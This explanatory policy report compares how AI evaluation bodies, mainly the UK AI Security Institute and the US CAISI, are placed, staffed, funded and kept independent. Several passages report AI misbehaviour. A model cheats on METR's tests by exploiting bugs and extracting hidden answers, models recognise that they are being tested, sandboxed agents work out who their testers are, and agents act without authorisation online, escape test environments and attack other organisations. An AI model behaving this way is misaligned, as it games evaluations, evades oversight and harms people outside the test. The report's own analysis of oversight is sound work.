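# Where to place a new AI evaluation or oversight body, and how to staff it

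## What an AI evaluation body does and where it can be placed

An AI evaluation body tests artificial intelligence systems and reports what they can do and how safely they behave. Governments began to create such bodies in 2023, mainly to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has a law to enforce.

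Each time, somebody had to decide whether the new body would start inside an existing agency (its host), stand alone, or stay outside government. The right choice depends on the body's job, and people use the word "oversight" for at least four different jobs.

### Four jobs that need different powers

AI evaluation bodies test AI models. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity, and split the work into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Testers most need access to the model. In a black-box test they only send inputs and read outputs, in a white-box test they study the model's internal workings, and gray-box tests fall in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in gray- and white-box tests that involve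 national security, because the results could show someone how to misuse the model. They would leave routine benchmarks to a private market under public supervision. Their study describes who does what in each industry but does not measure whether the arrangement works.

A tester can do all this without any power to punish, but it needs pre-deployment access, meaning that the developer hands over the model before public release. In the UK, developers give this access voluntarily. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), they can withdraw it at any time, and nobody is required to tell Parliament when a developer refuses.

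A body that writes standards needs technical credibility and the cooperation of firms, which know their products best. Stein and colleagues note that in telecommunications and power-grid cybersecurity, firms that shared information sped up standards writing. Such a body can therefore be closer to industry than any other in the oversight system, provided it does not also decide who has met the standards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principle that those who set the rules should not apply them, for the private evaluators that several US states now plan to license.

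An incident investigator starts work after something has gone wrong, when the people with the evidence have the least reason to share it, so it needs legal powers to compel them. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, lists powers that US agencies already use, such as subpoenas for documents and testimony, and the Federal Trade Commission's authority to study an industry without first alleging a breach of law. The investigator also needs to be independent of government, because the cause of an accident may be a bad rule or a regulator's failure to apply a good one.

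Enforcement needs the most power and the most independence from industry. The AI Now Institute uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its model. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, which is largely why companies obey it. In the institute's view, fines alone have become little more than a routine expense for the biggest technology firms.

These jobs interfere with each other. A developer that voluntarily gives a tester access to an unreleased model will probably share less if the tester can block the release. Kalkar and colleagues would address this by treating test findings as evidence for regulators, courts and insurers to weigh for themselves. The drawback is that a tester that finds something alarming can only document it.

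### The possible placements

The classic list of options is the *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation. SCSP published it in June, some months before the British and American institutes opened. It proposed an authority that would identify high-consequence uses of AI and review tools case by case, which is a different job from testing frontier models. SCSP argued from principle and did not look at how comparable agencies had fared.

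An office inside an existing agency, such as the Department of Commerce, avoids the cost and delay of creating a new agency and can use the host's legal authority. But SCSP expected the host to adapt the new mission to fit its existing ones, and other departments to doubt that the office was neutral.

A standalone agency gives the work a home of its own, with its own institutional memory, and no older duty can crowd it out. It also costs the most to set up, since it starts without a personnel department, computer systems or lawyers. SCSP worried too that it would draw decisions away from the agencies that understand medicine or banking. A one-page draft version, SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, adds that a new agency may struggle to attract and keep qualified staff. (SCSP also considered a unit in the White House. It would stand on neutral ground among the departments, but it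 could not regulate.)

SCSP described its standalone agency as independent, conflating two forms that American law long kept separate. The head of an executive agency serves at the president's pleasure. An independent commission has several members, and for most of the past century Congress could protect them from dismissal without cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) extends the consequence to the heads of most independent regulatory agencies, though a separate ruling the same day preserved the Federal Reserve's special position. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the holding covers multi-member agencies that exercise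 executive power. Making an American AI regulator a commission would therefore give it several heads instead of one, but little more protection from dismissal. A commission that only tested models and published results might argue that it exercises no executive power, but it would be risky to design an institution that depends on winning that argument.

Another option is a federally funded research and development centre, which the government pays for and a contractor runs. SCSP treated it as a way to staff an authority placed elsewhere, with a small core of officials making the decisions and the centre providing analysis and recommendations. Expertise lasts longer than with borrowed staff, and there are fewer conflicts of interest. The savings are doubtful, though, and the conflicts return if the centre takes on private clients to cover its costs. The form suits testing but not enforcement,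 because the contractor only makes recommendations.

SCSP's list does not include the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules under a public regulator. Interest in private oversight has grown since. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a market of private auditors, so that companies do not assess their own work and oversight does not rely entirely on governments for skill and speed.

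*AI in Criminal Justice*, a report by students at Stanford Law School (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), scored four types of public body on six criteria, including ease of start-up, expertise and stability. None did well on all six. Advisory committees were quick to create but easy to lose, while expert commissions lasted longer but were much harder to set up.

### Independence, and the bargain with a host

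A body can have one kind of independence and lack the others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides independence into five parts in its guidance for regulators: clear roles, transparency and accountability, finance, leadership, and staff behaviour. Its *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), based on a survey of 48 regulators, adds that formal safeguards work only if they shape daily practice. For an AI evaluation body, the four kinds that matter most are independence in law, money, appointments and publication.

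A body can have more independence in practice than in law. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), for example, describes the EU AI Office as a quasi-agency, with some freedom in how it operates but no legal independence from the Commission department it is part of.

Funding is more disputed. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates those fees with the industry every five years. The institute sees this arrangement as a route to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Kalkar and colleagues consider the same fees a precedent worth copying, provided that a separate administrator holds the money and no company picks its own examiner. Still, both groups object to letting companies bargain with the examiners they pay.

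Appointments cover who hires the leadership and who can dismiss it, which is what the Supreme Court changed for American commissions.

The freedom to publish findings gets the least attention, and even a body outside government can lack it. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post reporting the results. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and changed no conclusion. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public material, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

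A host affects all four. It provides a payroll, lawyers and a personnel office from the first day. It may be able to arrange security clearances, which Stein and colleagues think examiners should hold before they look inside highly capable models. It also lends legal authority and a recognized name. A developer that would ignore an unknown office will probably respond to a ministry.

In return, the host sets the body's priorities, which can change when the minister does. The host's pay scales also apply to the body's staff, whom AI companies would pay far more. Kalkar and colleagues suggest, for a similar reason, that it may be wise to exempt the body that licenses private evaluators from government salary caps. The host usually also has a say in what is published under its name and when. A host that uses or promotes AI itself poses a subtler problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*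 (2026) warns that auditors who sit inside the agency they audit may share its blind spots.

Some of these drawbacks are tolerable for a while but damaging if they become permanent. This is the argument for incubation, in which the new body builds its staff and methods inside a host. Separation, whether planned or only possible, would come later and give the body its own legal standing, budget or leadership.

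### One model, three scores

A well-placed body still has to produce results that others accept, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard that is. METR used its standard set of software tasks to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

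METR then had to decide how to score those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Each way of handling cheating attempts has a flaw. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with rival developer Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. METR did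 not call any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It added that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the result partly depends on the tester's own choices.

METR could stop there because it only had to inform. Now suppose a law placed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above a hypothetical 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that threshold on the standard method, though its confidence interval just touches it, and above it on the other two. An agency would have to fix the scoring rule before the test, and so decide whether the law concerns what a model achieves within the rules or what it can get done by any means. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the second is arguably the better question, since a model that breaks out of its test has demonstrated a skill. The developer would prefer the first. If the statute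 were vague, a judge could end up settling the dispute, and the AI Now Institute explains that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

METR did judge that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. But it based that judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Such evidence is reasonable for forming an opinion, but it is a weak basis for a regulator to stop a release.

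Evaluation is difficult for reasons other than cheating. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that a model's generality makes it hard to evaluate. A system built to match faces is either right or wrong, because its makers settled what "right" meant when they defined the task. But a general-purpose model writes arguments and judgements, which have no agreed standard of correctness. Even when a machine can check the answer, as with computer code, the result can mislead. They cite work in which programs that passed their automatic checks were often still unfit for use. Models can also notice that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, so the model may behave differently elsewhere.

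Older fields have dealt with unproven methods by testing the methods themselves. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where reviewers examine the evidence behind a method before anyone relies on it. They want AI evaluators to disclose when no validated method exists for the question at hand. For now, evaluators would have to do so often.

### Why experts are scarce

An evaluator's judgement matters more when the methods are contested. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Developers hold the models, the data and the usage logs, so the people who work for them learn the most about frontier models. Many people in the pool share social circles and a view of which risks matter, so a body could hire from it without any financial conflicts and still ask only the questions that developers already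 ask themselves.

Computing power is concentrated too. The AI Now Institute notes that large-scale tests will probably run on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI products that an overseer would have to examine. Evaluators also have little time between releases, which Kalkar and colleagues estimate are about two months apart on average at the leading developers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like access. This would ease the shortage of access, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication have already begun.

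A public evaluation body for a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of people. Stein and colleagues based this estimate on industries where the state does much of the checking itself. They counted about 1,800 staff for US aviation audits and 1,200 for medical devices, 70 to 90 percent of them technical specialists, and scaled those figures to the AI industry of 2024. They call this a first, rough approximation, and the size of an industry is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. Still, they expected that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors, in which case a team of thirty might cover only two or three threats at once.

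SCSP's staffing options are all ways to work around the talent shortage. Permanent employees build lasting capacity, but they are expensive and lose touch with a field whose advances happen inside companies. Fellows on loan from industry or universities bring current knowledge, but they take what they learned with them when they leave, perhaps to a competitor of the firm they reviewed. Part-time contractors cost less but may not supply enough hours for a difficult case. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of candidates further. The AI Now Institute, which criticizes the revolving door between regulators and industry, concedes that closing it can leave an agency unable to hire top talent.

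Placement and staffing are therefore hard to settle separately. Four questions show how any body settled them, whether it is an AI institute about three years old or a nuclear regulator from the 1970s. Who was its host? Where did its first experts come from? How did it write down and teach its doctrine, the methods, thresholds and rules of conduct that let different examiners reach the same judgement? And what happened when it separated from its host or, if it never left, when the host changed?

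## The UK AI Security Institute: a research team inside a ministry

### From taskforce to institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started as a temporary team. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. The taskforce sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry only a few months old. In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

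The institute's job was to gather information. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper, states its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Because Parliament passed no law to create the institute, ministers could set it up quickly and change it without anyone's approval. It had no power to demand a model from a developer or block a release.

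Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, used that freedom in February 2025, when he renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In a letter about the institute, Kyle promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed of its work, but such a promise binds only the minister who makes it.

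### Where the experts came from

To compete with AI companies for staff, the taskforce could pay technical experts an allowance on top of civil service salaries. Several of its senior staff came from these companies. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The taskforce also brought in outside groups, including the team that later became METR.

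The institute formed links with the intelligence services early. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's advisory board alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute still works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, on both attack and defence. A new body outside government could probably have hired some of the same researchers, but it would have struggled to recruit the head of an intelligence agency to its board within months.

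By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. His *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) compared the task with that of Britain's first factory inspectors, four people given responsibility for thousands of mills in 1833. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that each threat needs a dozen auditors, so a hundred experts could cover about eight threats at once if they did nothing else. Many do research or build tools, so the real number is lower.

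The institute has also shared senior people with the centre of government. In August 2025 the Prime Minister made Leung his adviser on AI while she was still chief technology officer. She split her time between the two jobs and reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). This gave the institute's findings a direct route to the Prime Minister. It also meant that the head of its technical work was advising on how to make money from AI. When Leung stepped back in September 2026, Narayan thanked her in one statement for building up the institute and for setting up AI Growth Zones across the country.

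Jade Leung's departure also showed the risk of relying on one person for two jobs. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September, for personal reasons, and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to a new AI Taskforce in Downing Street. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) named no successor as adviser. The institute lost its full-time technical head and the Prime Minister lost his AI adviser during a dispute over access to American models. However, one departure is weak evidence about turnover in general, and she stayed involved part-time.

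### How it wrote down its methods

In early 2024 the institute published its approach to evaluations, which set out four kinds of test:

- Automated tests put large numbers of questions or tasks to a model.
- In red-teaming, experts try to get past a model's safeguards.
- Human uplift studies measure whether people who have the model do better at a harmful task than people who do not.
- Agent tests give the model tools and let it act over many steps.

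The institute said from the start that it would not declare any system safe, because the methods were too immature.

That May it released Inspect, its software for running such tests, as open source, so anyone can use or change it. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks and, usually, the expected answers. The solver controls how the model works on the tasks, including which prompts and tools it gets. The scorer marks the result. Inspect also keeps a log of each run, so a second examiner can see what the model did and repeat the test.

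This is a good way to teach doctrine, because a new examiner who opens an old test sees every choice the last examiner made, which few written manuals show. But somebody still has to make those choices. For example, software could not have decided how METR should score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

Joint tests show whether an institute's methods work when another team uses them. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. A new international network of institutes also ran a joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no institute needed Meta's permission. If two teams get different scores from the same model on the same test, at least one of them has made a choice that it did not write down, which a national institute working alone might never notice.

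In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summed up two years of testing. Staff compared models with people wherever they could. In chemistry and biology, they asked models to write laboratory protocols and compared the results to those of experts with PhDs. To assess autonomy, they tested models on simplified versions of two worrying abilities, automating AI research and copying themselves onto other computers, and on the skills models would need first.

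The Institute graded cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, which can require ten years of experience. These figures come from DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Ministers can easily understand comparisons with humans, which helps a body whose job is to inform. Such comparisons can also mislead, since a model that passes a simplified test of self-replication has not shown that it could copy itself in the real world, where people would try to stop it.

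The results for safeguards were more encouraging. The institute's red-teamers looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. If the red-teamers had also become more skilled, the safeguards improved by more than that. Still, several hours is not long for a determined attacker, and the red-teamers found some way past the protections of every system they tested.

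Agents are harder to test safely than chatbots. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that its staff had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running risky software. They had tried to hide where it was, but the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In August the institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests.

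An agent that recognises its tester makes the score less reliable, and one that can act outside the test may also harm people who never agreed to take part. The developers also found this out that summer, when their agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. An evaluation body therefore needs rules for its own conduct as well as for scoring models. It has to decide when an agent may use the live internet, who can stop a run, and whom to tell when an agent escapes.

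In October 2026 the government asked the institute to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital ministry on responses to incidents involving AI agents, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The institute knows more about such incidents than most of the government does. But its own tests could cause one, which is a good reason for somebody else to investigate if that happens.

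### The host disappears

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first day. Responsibility for the institute, for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, also announced the AI Taskforce that Leung would later advise. Its job is to lead the government's AI strategy and find opportunities for growth, and it is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce.

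The move gave the institute a more powerful host. Narayan, who had been a junior minister in DSIT, now attends cabinet. The move also separated testing from regulation. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, the work on AI regulation went to the enlarged business department. Narayan holds posts in both departments, so one minister still connects the people who test models with the people who would write a law about them, but a future Prime Minister could easily appoint a separate minister to each.

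Hogarth, who still chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cited industry estimates that the reorganisation could take six months. Verdict gave the opposing argument that a ministry for science alone made it harder to connect research with the needs of industry. That argument concerns science policy in general and has little bearing on where to put a team that tests models.

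The visible damage to the institute has been small. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release in early September, about six weeks after the reorganisation was announced. Some staff may still have resigned, and people who leave because of a reorganisation may take months to go. Some of the disruption was only administrative. The government's page for the AI Security Institute places it in the Cabinet Office, but at the end of November the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

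The Cabinet Office, the institute's new host, has a conflict of interest that may matter more. It now leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, so it wants officials to use these systems and also employs the people who look for faults in them. DSIT had the same problem because it promoted the AI industry. Nobody has shown that either department changed a test result. But no law protects the institute, so its only safeguards are the professional standards of its staff and the embarrassment a minister would face if caught interfering.

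### The interruption of September 2026

The institute depends on developers as well as ministers. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain's pre-release access to frontier models was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

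When Burnham was asked about it in Parliament on 9 September, he replied in general terms about the risks and benefits of AI. The Cabinet Office said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model, Mythos 5.1.

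Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. It cited two anonymous sources, a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* recounted.

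How much access the institute lost is unclear. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* described the October announcement as the reversal of a White House ban. Infosecurity Magazine went further and wrote that the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the US. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers never confirmed any loss beyond one Anthropic model. Narayan did not list all the models the institute was testing in October. The one he named came from Google, while Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The best evidence that the institute regained access to those two companies' models is therefore Narayan's general assurance.

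The episode fits the warning about voluntary access in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. MPs were asking about Mythos 5.1 because a newspaper had written about it. The episode also showed that another government can interfere with an agreement between a British institute and an American company, a weakness few people had discussed before. Narayan seemed to accept this, saying that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...".

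A British law forbidding companies to sell a model in the UK until the institute had tested it would have helped only partly. It would have given developers that wanted British customers a reason to cooperate. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, suggests something similar in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He says Britain should not need developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. But a company that the White House had asked to wait would probably release the model later in Britain, and the law would not cover a model that the company used only inside its American offices.

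Diplomacy seems to have restored access, and the institute's position inside government helped. A cabinet minister could raise the problem with Washington as a matter between allies. An independent agency would have had to ask a minister to do this, and the minister might have had other priorities.

### More money, and a letter to the Prime Minister

The institute was already the best-funded body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, put its 2025 funding from the government at £240 million and its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million a year for its American counterpart. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government promised it another £120 million, almost twice its annual budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £100 million for a separate laboratory to detect and track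 biological threats. The money can pay for staff and computers, but it cannot give the institute access to a model that a developer refuses to share.

A month later, on 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to warn the Prime Minister about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). AI companies already use their models to help make the next ones, and the directors thought full recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, but said they were highly uncertain. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham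 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The warning rested partly on the institute's own measurements. In 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the figure was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks nearly three times as long in a year, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long. A trend in cyber tasks is only indirect evidence about whether AI can build better AI, so the directors' stated uncertainty is appropriate. They also warned that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which drew on Politico's account of the letter.

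The next day, Burnham cited the letter when speaking to a committee of senior MPs. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also offered other countries the institute's help and gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

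Few regulators could get a technical warning from their own staff to the head of government, and then to Parliament, in a day. That speed is the best evidence for keeping the institute where it is. But the public read the letter because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and the warning supported a policy he was about to announce. If the directors had written that his government was buying unsafe systems, he could have kept the letter to himself, at least for a while.

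Helping to write international standards would also change the institute's job, because the same team would run tests and help define what counts as passing. Kalkar and colleagues warn against this overlap, which would lead developers to read the institute's tests differently. The conflict is mild while the standards are proposals and the institute cannot enforce them, but it would become serious if Parliament made them binding.

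### The argument over a law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November, Kyle said that a bill would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers. If the bill had passed, DSIT would have developed the institute and then made it independent before the department itself ceased to exist.

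The government never introduced the bill. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records that in January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that existing regulators would deal with AI, using the institute's findings. By August Narayan was saying he would consider compulsory testing if necessary, but did not want to obsess over the mechanism. Pressure on him grew after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a letter of 4 September published by the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

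In his October speech Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even incident reporting might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that were attacked, and not to the companies whose AI carried out the attack.

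Narayan defends the present arrangement by arguing that expertise has to come first. He rightly pointed out that the laws protecting children in factories achieved little before 1833 because the state could not enforce them. But the inspectors of 1833 also had a legal right to enter the mills. The institute has the opposite problem from the early factory laws, because it has plenty of expertise but no right of entry.

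People who want an AI law disagree about what should happen to the institute. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), by a Labour politician, proposed making the institute the regulator because it already has the technical knowledge. It would enforce a ban, passed by Parliament, on the pursuit of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at most mental work. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for a single independent oversight body with its own statute and the power to impose sanctions. The committee is concerned with AI throughout the economy, including profiling and biometric data, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A team that specialises in weapons and cyberattacks could do only part of that work.

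The Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade proposed the clearest division of roles. In November 2026 it recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce ministers' decisions. The regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. The committee had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps the committee found in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models.

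Developers would be less open with the institute if it became a regulator that could ban their models. A separate regulator would avoid that problem, but it would need people who understand the institute's results well enough to defend them in court. Those people are scarce, and the institute is the most obvious place to find them.

A narrower law might be enough for now. Parliament could give the institute a right of access to any frontier model offered in Britain and require it to tell Parliament when a developer refuses. The institute would stay in the Cabinet Office and have no power to punish. Such a law would not have overcome a request from the White House in September, but it would have forced the institute to tell MPs about it.

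## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: an office inside a standards agency

The American office has no more legal power than AISI, but it was created inside a very different organization, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and staff in its six laboratories develop measurement methods and agree on technical standards with the companies that will use them. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute to help carry it out. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025.

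### Why a standards agency

NIST's technical reputation probably made it an attractive host for the center. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (a Washington policy group), presents NIST's encryption standards as a model for AI safety tests. Companies trusted those standards enough to build on them, and a new office would have needed years to earn the same trust.

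NIST also had no power to punish anyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* explains that NIST works with industry and partly on its behalf. A developer could therefore show NIST an unreleased model knowing that NIST could not block the release. But NIST had to rely on developers' goodwill. Under Biden, the leading developers agreed to share details of their models voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

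### What came with the host

The new office also inherited NIST's problems. Congress has given NIST less money than it requested since the 2022 fiscal year. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NIST struggled to recruit specialists and to retain their knowledge when they left. NIST's offices are reportedly "crumbling". The condition of the buildings matters because some AI tests require the evaluator to hold a copy of the model, which must be stored somewhere secure against foreign spies.

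Pay is a bigger obstacle. In 2025 the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, and bonuses could not raise the total pay of a worker on that scale above $250,600. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, compares these limits with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Senior researchers earn at least five times the federal cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost some of them more than the lower salary. The British taskforce avoided part of this problem by paying technical experts an allowance from the start.

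CAISI has still hired good people. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says many people consider the office's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. But a team that depends on a few people willing to take a large pay cut is fragile, particularly at an agency with a record of losing knowledge when staff leave.

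The Department of Commerce has its own conflict of interest. It exists to promote economic growth, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it the job of promoting exports of American AI as well as evaluating AI models. Worrying test results could hurt those exports if the model is American and help them if it is Chinese. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already shifted CAISI's focus towards national security and foreign AI in June 2025. There are good reasons to test Chinese models, but a department that wants to sell American ones has an extra reason to test the Chinese ones first. A host department can influence an evaluator through the choice of which models to test, without changing any scores.

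The Action Plan also did little to strengthen CAISI's legal position, because it recommends tasks to agencies but does not bind them. No statute establishes the office, so the administration can change its mission as easily as British ministers can change AISI's.

### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. An administration that distrusts one developer shrinks an already small pool of candidates, and higher pay would not solve this problem.

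Chris Fall replaced Burns. In May, without explanation, Commerce took down a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary testing framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

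That same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, even though more voluntary testing should have made the office more important. The testing continued.

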